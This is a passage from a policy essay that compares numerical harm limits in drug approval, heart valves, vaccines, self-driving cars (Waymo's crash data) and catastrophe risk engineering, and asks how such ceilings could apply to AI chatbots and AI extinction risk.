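Jones starts with a VSL of about $10 million for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live, which makes a year of life worth $250,000. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. Suppose that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of ending humanity in each year that people use it. Using it for longer is worthwhile as long as:

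annual risk of extinction × value of a year of life ≤ annual growth

At the start, the annual risk is 1% and a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Multiplying them gives 6%, which is less than 10%, so people should go ahead. As they get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption. They should stop when it is worth ten, because 1% × 10 = 10%. If the annual risk is 2%, they should never start, because 2% × 6 is already 12%.

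How soon they reach the stopping point depends on the curvature of utility, which is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Jones represents it with a parameter, γ. When γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption always adds the same amount to their well-being, however rich they already are. When γ is 2 or more, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being approaches a maximum that no amount of wealth can exceed. With an annual risk of 1%, Jones gets these results:

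| Curvature (γ) | Years of using AI | Increase in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Two people who agree about every danger and benefit of AI could still disagree about the acceptable chance of extinction, with one accepting 1 in 3 and the other only 1 in 50. Wage studies do little to settle this disagreement, because a 1 in 10,000 risk at work is very different from a 1 in 3 chance that everyone dies. Jones uses the VSL only to set the value of a year of life today, and the acceptable risk then depends on the assumed utility curve. Jones also says the annual risks are "completely made up" for illustration.

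When γ is 2 or more, even infinite consumption would justify only a small risk of extinction. But Jones finds that large extinction risks could be worth taking if AI also cured diseases, because extra years of life don't lose their value in the way that extra consumption does. In the model, people with low incomes would accept more risk than the rich because they have more to gain from growth, but both groups would face the same risk of extinction.

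That calculation is like deciding whether to sell the chatbot at all. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, instead assumes that AI development will go ahead and asks how much to spend on safeguards. At a VSL of $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US GDP per person. But in the main version of the model, safeguards can eliminate at most half of a one-time 1% risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, even with no weight on future generations. In most of the other cases Jones tries, the best amount is at least 1% of GDP a year, but it can fall to zero if the risk is low and safeguards do little to reduce it.

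## Harm thresholds in drug and medical device approval

For decades, medicines regulators have approved products that they know will injure or kill some patients. AI developers face the same decision about whether to allow a product that will harm some people. Regulators seldom set a maximum rate of harm, and when they have, it has been for harms common enough to measure in a trial.

### Why drugs have no single limit

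The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug only if the company shows that it is safe, meaning that its benefits outweigh its risks. *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (FDA, 2023) explains that FDA judges safety this way because all drugs can have adverse effects. Reviewers consider how serious the disease is, how good the existing treatments are, what the drug does for patients, and what harm it causes and how doctors could limit that harm. They record the evidence and their conclusions under each heading, then make an overall judgement without using a formula, a method FDA calls "structured, qualitative".

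A single risk limit for all drugs would ignore how much each drug helps patients. Suppose a drug causes fatal liver failure in 1 patient in 1,000. If it cuts the death rate from a cancer from 50% to 40%, treating 1,000 patients prevents 100 deaths and causes one. A drug with the same risk that only relieves hay fever would cause one death without preventing any. A limit strict enough to block the hay fever drug would also block the cancer drug. The FDA accordingly tolerates less risk when patients already have safer options, and when healthy people will take the drug to prevent a disease.

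FDA can also change a drug's balance of benefit and risk by approving it only for the patients who benefit most, at a lower dose, or with a prominent warning. The agency is more willing to approve a risky drug if patients can tell early whether it is working, because those it doesn't help can stop before they have been exposed to much of the risk.

If nobody can predict which patients will benefit from a drug, the FDA may refuse it even though some patients would choose to take it. For opioids and other drugs that people abuse, the agency also counts harm to people who never had a prescription. A chatbot developer would not meet this standard by pointing out that users chose its product.

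FDA's case-by-case judgments are hard for outsiders to predict, as is the "holistic judgment" in AI companies' safety frameworks. But FDA, unlike an AI company, does not sell the products it judges, and it publishes its reviews of the drugs it approves.

### The limits for diabetes drugs

FDA did set numerical harm thresholds for one class of drugs, those that treat diabetes. Companies had long won approval for these drugs by showing that they lowered blood sugar. Then an analysis of 42 trials suggested that one of them, rosiglitazone, raised the risk of a heart attack by 43% (FDA, 2018). This was alarming because heart and artery disease is already the leading cause of death among people with diabetes.

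The FDA's guidance *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) asked companies to compare the rates of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths with and without a new diabetes drug. A risk ratio of 1.3 means 30% more events with the drug. Before approval, the upper bound of the 95% confidence interval for this ratio had to be below 1.8. If it was above 1.3, the company would generally have to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3.

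FDA agreed to approve a drug before the evidence could rule out an increase in heart attacks of nearly 80%, which is different from accepting an increase of that size. It warned that a best estimate of 1.5 for the risk ratio would not reassure it, even with an upper bound below 1.8. FDA did not explain in the guidance why it set the final limit at 1.3, though most of its advisers had thought a limit between 1.2 and 1.4 reasonable.

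### How much evidence the limits required

The limits determine how many events a trial has to record. Statisticians work with the natural logarithm of the risk ratio, which is 0 if the drug makes no difference. If a trial records D events, split about evenly between the drug group and the comparison group, the standard error of that logarithm is:

√(2/D + 2/D) = 2/√D

The upper bound is 1.96 standard errors above the estimate. The estimate also varies by chance, but 90% of the time it will be no more than 1.28 standard errors above the true value. A drug that makes no difference therefore has a 90% chance of passing if:

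ln(margin) = (1.96 + 1.28) × 2/√D

D = 4(1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln margin)²

A margin of 1.8 requires about 122 events, and a margin of 1.3 requires about 611, five times as many. FDA reports that the maker of semaglutide planned its trial around the 1.8 margin and at least 122 events. *Design of the liraglutide effect and action in diabetes* (Marso, Poulter and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial planned around the 1.3 margin and at least 611 events. Because only 1.8% of patients were expected to have an event each year, that trial needed 8,754 patients and several years.

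Companies had previously collected far less evidence. In 2008, FDA reviewers had 40 cardiovascular events for saxagliptin, 38 for liraglutide and 18 for alogliptin. Even if 18 events were split evenly between the groups, the upper bound on the risk ratio would be about 2.5, so the data could not rule out that the drug more than doubled the risk.

A harmful drug could still pass the stricter test. With 611 events, a drug that truly raised the risk by 20% would have about a 1 in 6 chance of passing. Among patients like those in the liraglutide trial, it would cause about 36 extra events a year for every 10,000 people who took it.

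### Why FDA withdrew the limits

By 2018, companies had completed trials of eight drugs under the guidance. None of the trials showed an increase in the main cardiovascular events, and some of the drugs prevented them. According to RAPS's *FDA revamps safety testing for new type 2 diabetes*, a report from a professional society for regulatory specialists, FDA later approved drugs such as Jardiance and Victoza for reducing cardiovascular deaths.

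FDA withdrew the limits in March 2020. The draft guidance that replaced them, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), specifies how much evidence to collect but not how much risk to rule out. It recommends at least 4,000 patient-years on the new drug, including 1,500 patients treated for a year and 500 for two. By the rule of three, a side effect that never appeared in those 4,000 patient-years could still affect about 1 patient in 1,300 each year.

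The limits may have been worth the money even though no drug failed, because they may have led companies to abandon dangerous drugs early. The results for the drugs that survived cannot show whether that happened. The limits covered one kind of harm, but the trials FDA required also revealed others. Patients on saxagliptin were hospitalized for heart failure more often, and patients on canagliflozin had more amputations.

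### Heart valves

Artificial heart valves have had numerical limits for much longer. In 1993 FDA proposed testing new valves in randomised trials, while manufacturers wanted to compare them with the published record of older valves. The manufacturers' approach won (Grunkemeier, 2023, *The Story of OPC*). FDA used studies covering about 45,000 valve-years to work out how often each complication usually occurred. It called these rates "objective performance criteria", a term the manufacturers used to mean "currently acceptable complication rates".

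A new heart valve passed if its maker could show with 95% confidence that each complication occurred at less than twice the usual rate. The researchers who first suggested doubling the rate called their criteria "arbitrary". The FDA asked for 800 valve-years of data. For a complication that usually occurs at a rate of 1.2% a year, that much data would include about 10 cases for an ordinary valve and about 19 for a valve at the limit. The ordinary valve would have a calculated 20% chance of failing through bad luck.

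In *Safety, effectiveness and haemodynamic performance of a new stented aortic valve bioprosthesis* (2017), Klautz, Kappetein and colleagues applied the test to Avalus, a cow-tissue valve made by Medtronic, which funded the study.

| Complication | Limit (% per year) | Observed (% per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Clot that travels through the blood | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Clot on the valve | 0.4 | 0 |
| Any leak around the valve | 2.4 | 0.5 |
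| Major leak around the valve | 1.2 | 0 |
| Infection | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Any bleeding | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| Major bleeding | 1.8 | 2.7 |

The valve exceeded both limits on bleeding. Klautz and colleagues largely blamed blood-thinning drugs, which many of the patients were taking for other conditions. They may be right, since other tissue valves have had the same problem. But a chatbot developer could just as easily blame a user's suicide on depression that began before the user opened the app. FDA still approved the valve on 31 July 2017 (*Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)*, 2017), though by then it may have had more data than the published study.

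Klautz and colleagues counted the result for clots on the valve as a pass because they found none in about 405 valve-years. By the rule of three, the true rate could still have been as high as 0.74% a year, almost twice the limit. *Safety, Effectiveness, and Hemodynamic Performance of the Bovine Pericardium Organic Valvular Bioprosthesis* reports on another valve that exceeded the limit for clots because of a single case in 438 valve-years. With a limit this low, a few hundred valve-years are too few to show whether a valve meets it.

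After a meeting in 2012, the international committee responsible for the valve standard lowered all the usual rates. But it also stopped requiring statistical proof, so only the observed rate has to be below the limit. For a limit of 2.4% a year, this change would raise the maximum number of complications allowed in 800 valve-years from 11 to 19. A valve whose true rate was exactly at the limit would now pass about half the time. The criteria are also in the standard's 2021 edition, which *Long-term evaluation of TTK Chitra™ heart valve prosthesis* used to assess a mechanical valve.

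Grunkemeier, who helped design the approach and so is not a neutral judge of it, counts it as a success because only one approved valve has left the market over complications after surgery. The maker had avoided the test by getting that valve approved as a change to an existing one, and a later analysis found that the valve would have failed. The case is a good argument against exempting modified products from the test, which is relevant to AI because developers constantly modify their systems.

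Setting criteria like these also requires data from past use. Head, Mylotte and colleagues (2016) considered a newer technology, valves that doctors insert through a blood vessel. In *Considerations and recommendations for the introduction of objective performance criteria*, they recommended preset criteria only for new generations of these valves in high-risk patients, and randomised trials for healthier patients and new uses. Chatbots have no comparable literature on injuries, so nobody could yet work out the usual rate and double it.

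### Limits that device makers set for themselves

Most medical devices have no public limits like those for heart valves. Their makers instead follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks. It requires a company to write down its criteria for acceptable risk in advance, including criteria for harms whose probability it cannot estimate. Many companies set out their criteria in a grid of severity against probability. A company might accept a minor skin burn once in every 1,000 uses, but a death only if it expects fewer than one in every 10 million uses.

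The company then estimates each risk and compares it with the criteria. It must try to eliminate a hazard through design before relying on guards or alarms, and try those before relying on warnings. Finally, it judges whether the device's benefits outweigh its overall residual risk.

ISO 14971 does not specify how much risk is acceptable or require companies to publish their own criteria, although they must tell users about significant residual risks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI works similarly, and neither gives the public a way to object to a company's criteria.

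### A vaccine withdrawn over a rare harm

In August 1998, the FDA licensed RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. In the trials, 5 of about 10,000 vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, in which part of the bowel slides into the next part and blocks it, compared with 1 of about 4,600 infants who received a placebo. The difference could easily have been due to chance.

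By July 1999, the national reporting system had received 15 reports of the condition after vaccination, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised doctors to stop using the vaccine. The manufacturer withdrew it in October. Researchers eventually settled on a risk of roughly one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants, though estimates varied.

In the United States the balance was uncertain. Vaccinating all of the country's four million newborns each year would have caused about 400 cases of intussusception, most of them treatable, to prevent a disease that killed a few dozen children a year and sent tens of thousands to hospital. Worldwide, rotavirus killed around half a million children a year. Suppose it kills 1 child in 250 in a poor country, and a vaccine prevents half of those deaths. Vaccinating 10,000 children then saves 20 lives and causes one case of intussusception.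 Even if that case is fatal, the vaccine is clearly worth using. Some public health experts made this argument after the withdrawal, but governments were reluctant to use a vaccine that Americans had rejected.

Two replacement vaccines reached the US market in 2006 and 2008, after their makers had tested each on more than 60,000 infants. Later studies linked these vaccines to the same condition in between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100,000 infants, and regulators kept them on the market. The United States had rejected a risk of about 1 in 10,000 and accepted one a few times smaller, without announcing a limit. An AI developer with users worldwide would face the same problem if it set one limit for everyone, because a chatbot that is a poor substitute for a doctor may still be far better than no medical advice.

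### Paying the expected victims

Even a vaccine worth using will injure some children, so the US Congress set up a federal fund in 1986 to compensate them. At the time, lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. Families can claim from the fund without proving that anyone was at fault. A tax on vaccines pays for the fund, at 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. In return, manufacturers are largely immune from lawsuits over side effects they could not have avoided.

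The scheme partly solves the problem of proving who was harmed. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine and the period in which each must appear. If a child develops a listed injury within that period, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it unless there is evidence of another cause. Some families will receive money for injuries that would have happened anyway, but real victims are less likely to be turned away.

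The US National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program pays $250,000 for a death, less than 2% of the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life. That gives a manufacturer little reason to prevent deaths, so the program depends on the FDA to keep vaccines safe.

A similar fund for AI would be cheap. The hypothetical chatbot from the first section causes 5,200 serious harms a year among a billion users, so paying $250,000 for each would cost $1.3 billion a year, or $1.30 per user. Writing the table of injuries would be much harder. Intussusception is unusual enough that a case soon after a vaccination raises suspicion about the vaccine, but a suicide attempt soon after using a chatbot would not by itself implicate the chatbot.

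### AI sold as a medical device

The FDA treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease. It has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, mostly to read medical images. Most makers had to show that their device was "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, a comparison that does not involve a public limit on harm.

Under a 2022 law, the maker of a product that keeps changing can ask FDA to approve a plan that specifies which changes it will make to its model and how it will test them. The maker can then make those changes without a new application, but needs FDA's permission for any significant change outside the plan. This would make it harder for another product to avoid testing as the heart valve did.

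Regulation of mental health chatbots is less settled. When the FDA's advisers met in November 2025 to discuss mental health devices based on generative AI, the agency had not authorised any. In August 2025, Illinois had banned AI therapy without a licensed professional, regardless of its rate of harm.

The FDA's authority over a product depends on what its maker intends it for, so a company needs permission to market a chatbot as a treatment for depression but not to sell a general assistant, even if far more depressed people confide in the assistant. This rule gives companies a reason to claim less for their products, and it leaves the product with the most vulnerable users exempt from trials and review.

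### How well the comparison with AI holds

The main difference between general-purpose AI and medicine is that the AI has no defined use. A drug's label names a disease, a dose and a group of patients, so FDA can weigh benefits and risks for the same people. People use the same chatbot to write code, do homework and find comfort. FDA would not accept a drug that harmed psychotic patients on the grounds that it cured other people's headaches, but an overall ceiling for a chatbot allows harm to some users in exchange for benefits to others. Medicine has a similar problem to some extent, since doctors often prescribe drugs for uses that FDA never approved. Still, a developer could come closer to FDA's approach by setting separate ceilings for health advice, emotional support and users under 18.

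General-purpose AI also lacks a regulator who judges whether a product's benefits outweigh its risks before it goes on sale. In most cases the developer decides. A drug's label lists side effects and often how common they were in trials, but chatbot users usually see only a general warning about mistakes, with no rates.

After a drug is approved, its maker must report serious side effects to the FDA. Equivalent duties for AI developers are patchy, and the European and Californian rules described earlier focus mainly on high-risk systems and catastrophes.

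AI developers could copy trials more easily than any other part of the system. A developer could give a new model to a random half of consenting users and apply the 1.3 limit to serious harms. The invented chatbot causes 100 serious harms a week, so if the developer could identify them, the trial would reach 611 in about six weeks, while a diabetes drug trial takes years.

A new model that was 10% more dangerous than the last would pass this test about half the time. If ten models in a row were each 10% worse and all passed, the product would end up 2.6 times as dangerous as it was at the start. To prevent that, the developer would have to compare every model with the original baseline or set a ceiling on the harm rate.

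## Self-driving cars and the comparison with human drivers

Nobody knows the usual rate of injury for a chatbot, but driverless cars have an obvious benchmark. Police have recorded the crashes of human drivers for decades, and a robotaxi company can count how often its own cars crash over the same distance. It could therefore commit to a comparative standard, which limits the product's harm rate to some multiple of the human one:

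product's harm rate ≤ k × human drivers' harm rate

A comparative ceiling limits a self-driving car's rate of serious harm to k times the human rate. If k is 1, the car must be no worse than a human driver. If k is 0.2, its rate can be at most a fifth of the human rate. This ceiling changes as human driving gets better or worse, whereas an absolute ceiling, such as one death per 10 million hours, stays the same.

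A comparative standard is easier to defend in public because people would be accepting less of a harm they already live with. It also avoids much of the argument about which harms to attribute to the product. If the count includes every crash for both self-driving cars and human drivers, regardless of fault, nobody has to work out who caused each one.

### Waymo's record

Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, publishes its crash counts, mileage and method, so outsiders can redo its calculations. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

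| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's cars had about 180 crashes with injuries, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. They had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58. Even the 95% upper confidence bound for a count of three, about eight, is far below 58. Waymo's cars also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 86% fewer that injured cyclists, than human drivers would have had.

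Percentages like these don't show how much harm would remain if Waymo expanded. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. At Waymo's current rate, driving that far would result in about 35,000 crashes a year with a serious injury or death. The extrapolation is rough, because most American roads are unlike the streets where Waymo operates, but a 95% reduction could clearly still leave a very large number of victims.

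### Which humans, which roads and which crashes

Human drivers' crash rates vary widely by city. On the streets Waymo uses, they have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A self-driving car with 3 injury crashes per million miles would have 55% fewer than human drivers in San Francisco but 54% more than those in Phoenix. Waymo therefore uses local crash records and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Its comparison covers five cities, none of which gets much snow. It leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little, and cannot adjust for the time of day.

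Companies must report even light contact between a driverless car and anything else, but about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo raises the human rate to account for those unreported crashes. The adjustment is uncertain, but without it the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

Confusing crashes with crashed vehicles could also make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous as it is. The average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so in 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Waymo counts its own crashed vehicles, so only the 3.3 figure is a fair comparison.

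The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a sober person might ask whether Waymo drives better than they do. Nobody records how many miles sober people drive, so Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for them. But if, for example, impaired drivers had 30% of the injury crashes in 3% of the miles, the rate for everyone else would be about 2.7, and Waymo's would be 75% lower. Waymo also does better than people driving newer cars. In a study of insurance claims by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than recent models.

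Measuring harm per mile flatters a taxi slightly, because it drives empty between passengers. If a third of its miles are empty, a six-mile ride takes nine miles of driving, and the reduction per ride is 73% instead of 82%, compared with people who drive themselves. Robotaxis could also tempt people to travel more. At Waymo's rates, 5.6 of its miles produce as many injury crashes as one human-driven mile, so the service reduces injuries overall if at least 18% of its miles replace human driving. (Waymo's own answer is that total driving would have to grow by more than 80% before crashes increased, which doesn't follow from its figures.)

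The crash figures leave out some harms. Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car contributed to them, because police records treat human drivers the same way. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. If a patient died because of such a delay, the figures would not include the death.

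The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles. Its researchers judged which crashes a human driver would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that only 22% of the 736 crashes they examined, from several companies, met that standard. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans.

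Waymo did worse than human drivers in one city, Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). That result is based on IIHS data, which stop at the end of 2024. Waymo's longer record shows 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, so the early result may have come from a small sample or from software that Waymo has since improved. Waymo pools all its miles, which can hide differences like this between software versions.

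IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for Waymo's competitors because their mileage was not available. Regulators had required these companies to report crashes, but without the mileage nobody could tell whether, for example, ten crashes was a good or bad record.

### Deaths

Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths, and it reports them only together with serious injuries. If human drivers on the same streets had one fatal crash every 100 million miles, they would average 2.7 fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, and about 7% of the time they would have none. So even if Waymo had no fatal crashes over that distance, the evidence that it is safer than human drivers would fall just short of the usual 95% confidence.

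The drop in serious injuries makes a drop in deaths likely, since similar collisions cause both. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator. Its software avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it took the place of the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they come from the company's own simulation of crashes that humans had, which can't reveal a new kind of fatal mistake that only a driverless car would make.

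### "I think that society will"

In October 2025, at the TechCrunch Disrupt conference, an interviewer asked Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, whether the public would accept a death caused by a robotaxi if robotaxis made the roads safer. She replied, "I think that society will." *Waymo’s co-CEO on the challenge of scaling robotaxis safely* reports that she also said the cars would not be perfect, that Waymo plans on the assumption that serious incidents will happen, and that companies should still be accountable for being transparent. She wanted society to hold companies to a high enough safety standard. The Independent's *Waymo co-CEO says society will accept a death* reports that she challenged other companies to publish their safety records as Waymo does.

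Daily Dot reported that many people found the answer callous. Amy Witherite, a traffic safety lawyer, called it "deeply disturbing" that a business would accept human deaths in exchange for innovation (Witherite Law Group's *Fatalities Are Not Acceptable*). Her firm has an interest in the matter, but the reaction is easy to understand.

Mawakana had made a prediction about the public, but her critics took it as a judgement that some deaths are acceptable. She faced a backlash even though she had not said how much harm would be acceptable, and had said in the same interview that Waymo doesn't think in terms of how many incidents "are allowable".

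It also leaves a gap in Waymo's otherwise admirable openness. The company publishes a measured harm rate but says these results are not meant to establish what is "safe enough". Waymo decides what is safe enough before each software release, using acceptance criteria that its public safety data do not include. If its rate of injury crashes tripled, it would still be 47% below the human rate, and outsiders would have no published limit to hold the company to.

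### A number in a European footnote

European law suggests an acceptable rate of deaths from fully automated vehicles. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs their approval, a risk is "unreasonable" if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Manufacturers choose their own criteria for showing that their vehicles meet this standard. A footnote suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death every 10 million hours, as one such criterion.

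The regulation originally allowed manufacturers to register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each running 10 hours a day, would complete about 5.5 million hours a year, and the criterion would permit roughly one death every two years. By the rule of three, the manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to show that it met the criterion, which would take this fleet five and a half years. A million vehicles on the same schedule could produce the evidence in three days, but the criterion would permit 365 deaths a year.

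The number is weaker than a ceiling because the Commission calls it indicative and manufacturers may use another measure. It is also fairly lax. According to guidance from the JRC, the Commission's research centre, it is based on overall EU accident data and does not account for how well careful people drive or what the best technology can do, although under the regulation manufacturers are to consider both where they have data. The JRC adds that people are less willing to accept crashes by automated vehicles than by conventional ones, and that it may be good practice to tighten the criteria over time. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) left the footnote unchanged, while allowing for automated parking systems in unlimited numbers.

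### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. This is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Britain has not attached a number to this standard.

The Department for Transport's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes ten principles for judging whether a vehicle meets the standard. They describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out. Trials in Britain are too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a target, local crash records are unreliable, and collision statistics become available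 only after the decision to allow the vehicle on the road. The department also says it would be "unrealistic to expect that AVs will have zero collisions".

These are good reasons not to make a maximum harm rate the test for allowing cars on the road. An examiner can watch a car handle a roundabout, but can't watch 10 million hours of driving to check that it kills no one. However, a car could satisfy every examiner and still have a fault that kills someone once in a million trips. The department assumes that careful behaviour will lead to good outcomes. It will have to check this after launch, because the Act requires a yearly report on how the vehicles perform. A ceiling on the harm rate could be useful then, even though it is impractical before launch.

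The United Nations has adopted a similar standard. In June 2026 its forum for vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving (UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026)). The draft quoted by the Department for Transport requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers must test their systems in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, make a documented case that the systems are safe, and keep monitoring them after launch (UNECE's *ADS* (2026)).

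### How much safer people want the cars to be

When an earlier British government proposed the careful and competent standard, 56% of consultation respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, and others doubted that the vehicles could meet this one. People who answer consultations are not a random sample of the public, and only 15 of the 80 responses to the Department for Transport's 2025 call for evidence came from individuals. Several respondents argued that people expect far more of automated vehicles than of human drivers, and compared these vehicles with trains and planes.

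The department also commissioned six workshops with members of the public in three places. Participants moderately supported the standard, and were more willing to accept it once they understood that it was higher than the standard of the average driver. They tended to describe good driving in terms of behaviour rather than crash rates. A survey by the consultancy DG Cities found that setting the standard above that of a careful and competent driver could significantly increase public support.

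This evidence suggests that many people would not be satisfied with a car that was only as safe as the average driver. It doesn't show whether they want one twice as safe or ten times as safe, and people who think about driving in terms of behaviour may have no such multiple in mind.

### The cost of waiting

Requiring self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers can lead to more deaths if it delays cars that are already somewhat safer. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study that modelled this choice and found that releasing cars only marginally better than humans would prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

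Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers in a region kill 1,000 people a year and driverless cars could take over half the driving. Today's cars are 20% safer than humans, so they would prevent 100 deaths a year. In five years they will be 90% safer and would prevent 450 a year. If the region waits for the safer cars, 500 more people die over those five years, and the region gains nothing by waiting.

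The argument holds only if early release does not delay the better cars. If early crashes provoked a ban that kept the improved cars off the road for two extra years, the ban would lead to 900 deaths, more than early release had prevented. But cars may improve faster with more experience on real roads, which would strengthen the case for early release.

Even if the argument succeeds, it justifies releasing a car that is 20% safer but doesn't justify ending safety improvements there. The human baseline also becomes too lenient once a better product exists. A new competitor with 3.5 injury crashes per million miles would have a lower rate than human drivers in Waymo's cities but five times Waymo's rate. If its cars replaced Waymo's, more people would be hurt. A comparative standard should therefore use the best available alternative as its baseline, and that may not be human drivers for long.

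### New victims

Driverless cars will kill some people who would have survived with human drivers. Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people in a city and driverless cars would kill 20, including 5 who would have died either way. The switch would save 95 people and kill 15 others. The families of those 15 could truthfully say that their relatives would have lived if humans had kept driving, and the lives of 95 strangers may not console them.

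Frick could reply that the switch had improved even these victims' prospects beforehand, but that is true only if it reduced the risk for every group of road users. If self-driving cars halved deaths among passengers but doubled them among cyclists, total deaths could fall, but cyclists would have a strong complaint. Waymo's figures are reassuring because injury crashes fell by at least 82% among pedestrians, among cyclists and among motorcyclists.

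Both Britain and the EU have tried to protect people outside the car. Under one British draft principle, vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", and the EU forbids systems from putting their occupants' lives ahead of others'. The British principle would still allow some increase in a group's risk. A developer that wanted to rely on Frick's argument would need a stricter rule that no group's risk may rise at all.

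### Which AI products have a human baseline

Driving is unusually well suited to a standard that compares AI with humans. A self-driving car does the same job as the driver it replaces, and police record injuries from both, so their injury rates per mile can be compared. Software that reads medical scans is nearly as well suited, because researchers can give the same scans to radiologists and count the cancers that each misses. Software that summarises hospital records can be compared with humans on errors, since human records contain them too, but there is not yet a baseline for harm to patients.

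For a general chatbot, the choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines once in 10,000 answers, a nurse on a telephone line does so once in 100,000, and a typical website once in 1,000. The chatbot gives dangerous advice ten times as often as the nurse but a tenth as often as the website. The right comparison depends on what each user would otherwise have done, and a developer left to choose would probably pick the website. The developer could instead ask a sample of users where else they would have gone and weight the baselines by their answers, much as Waymo weights its districts.

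Other uses of AI have no human counterpart. No human friend talks to someone for six hours every night without getting tired, so nobody has measured how often such friendships end in a psychiatric crisis. Even where a human baseline exists, it describes people who make their mistakes separately. The record of human driving therefore includes nothing like a bad software update, which could give every car in a fleet the same fault overnight.

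## Tolerable probabilities for catastrophe

A developer that exceeds a ceiling of 100 serious harms a week can switch off a feature and cause fewer harms the next quarter. It may have no chance to correct its mistakes after an engineered pandemic, and it would have none after human extinction. Regulators of aviation and nuclear power still set numerical limits for disasters, but they limit the probability that engineers calculate in advance rather than the number that occur.

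### Counting accidents and modelling them

A frequency, like Waymo's injury crashes per million miles, can only be measured from past events. ChatGPT came out four years ago, and no AI system has killed millions of people since. If the risk were the same every year, four years without such an event would rule out, with 95% confidence, only probabilities above 53% a year. For extinction, the record is also biased, because anyone alive to check it would find no past extinction, however likely one had been.

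Engineers instead break a disaster into steps and estimate the chance of each. Suppose a reactor loses outside power once in 10 years, its backup generators fail to start 1 time in 1,000, and its operators then fail to restore power in time 1 time in 10. The modelled probability of a meltdown along this pathway is:

1/10 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 100,000 per year

Engineers can estimate the probability of a reactor accident without watching a reactor for 100,000 years, because each step leading to an accident is common enough to study separately. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI developers adopt two tools the nuclear industry uses to find these steps. An event tree starts from something going wrong and follows the consequences, while a fault tree starts from the disaster and works back to its causes.

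A modelled probability is only as reliable as its list of the ways a catastrophe could happen. For example, a single flood could cut the power lines and submerge the generators, so an engineer who multiplied their separate failure rates would badly underestimate the risk of losing both.

### One in a billion flight-hours

In aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour, or about one failure in 114,000 years of continuous flight.

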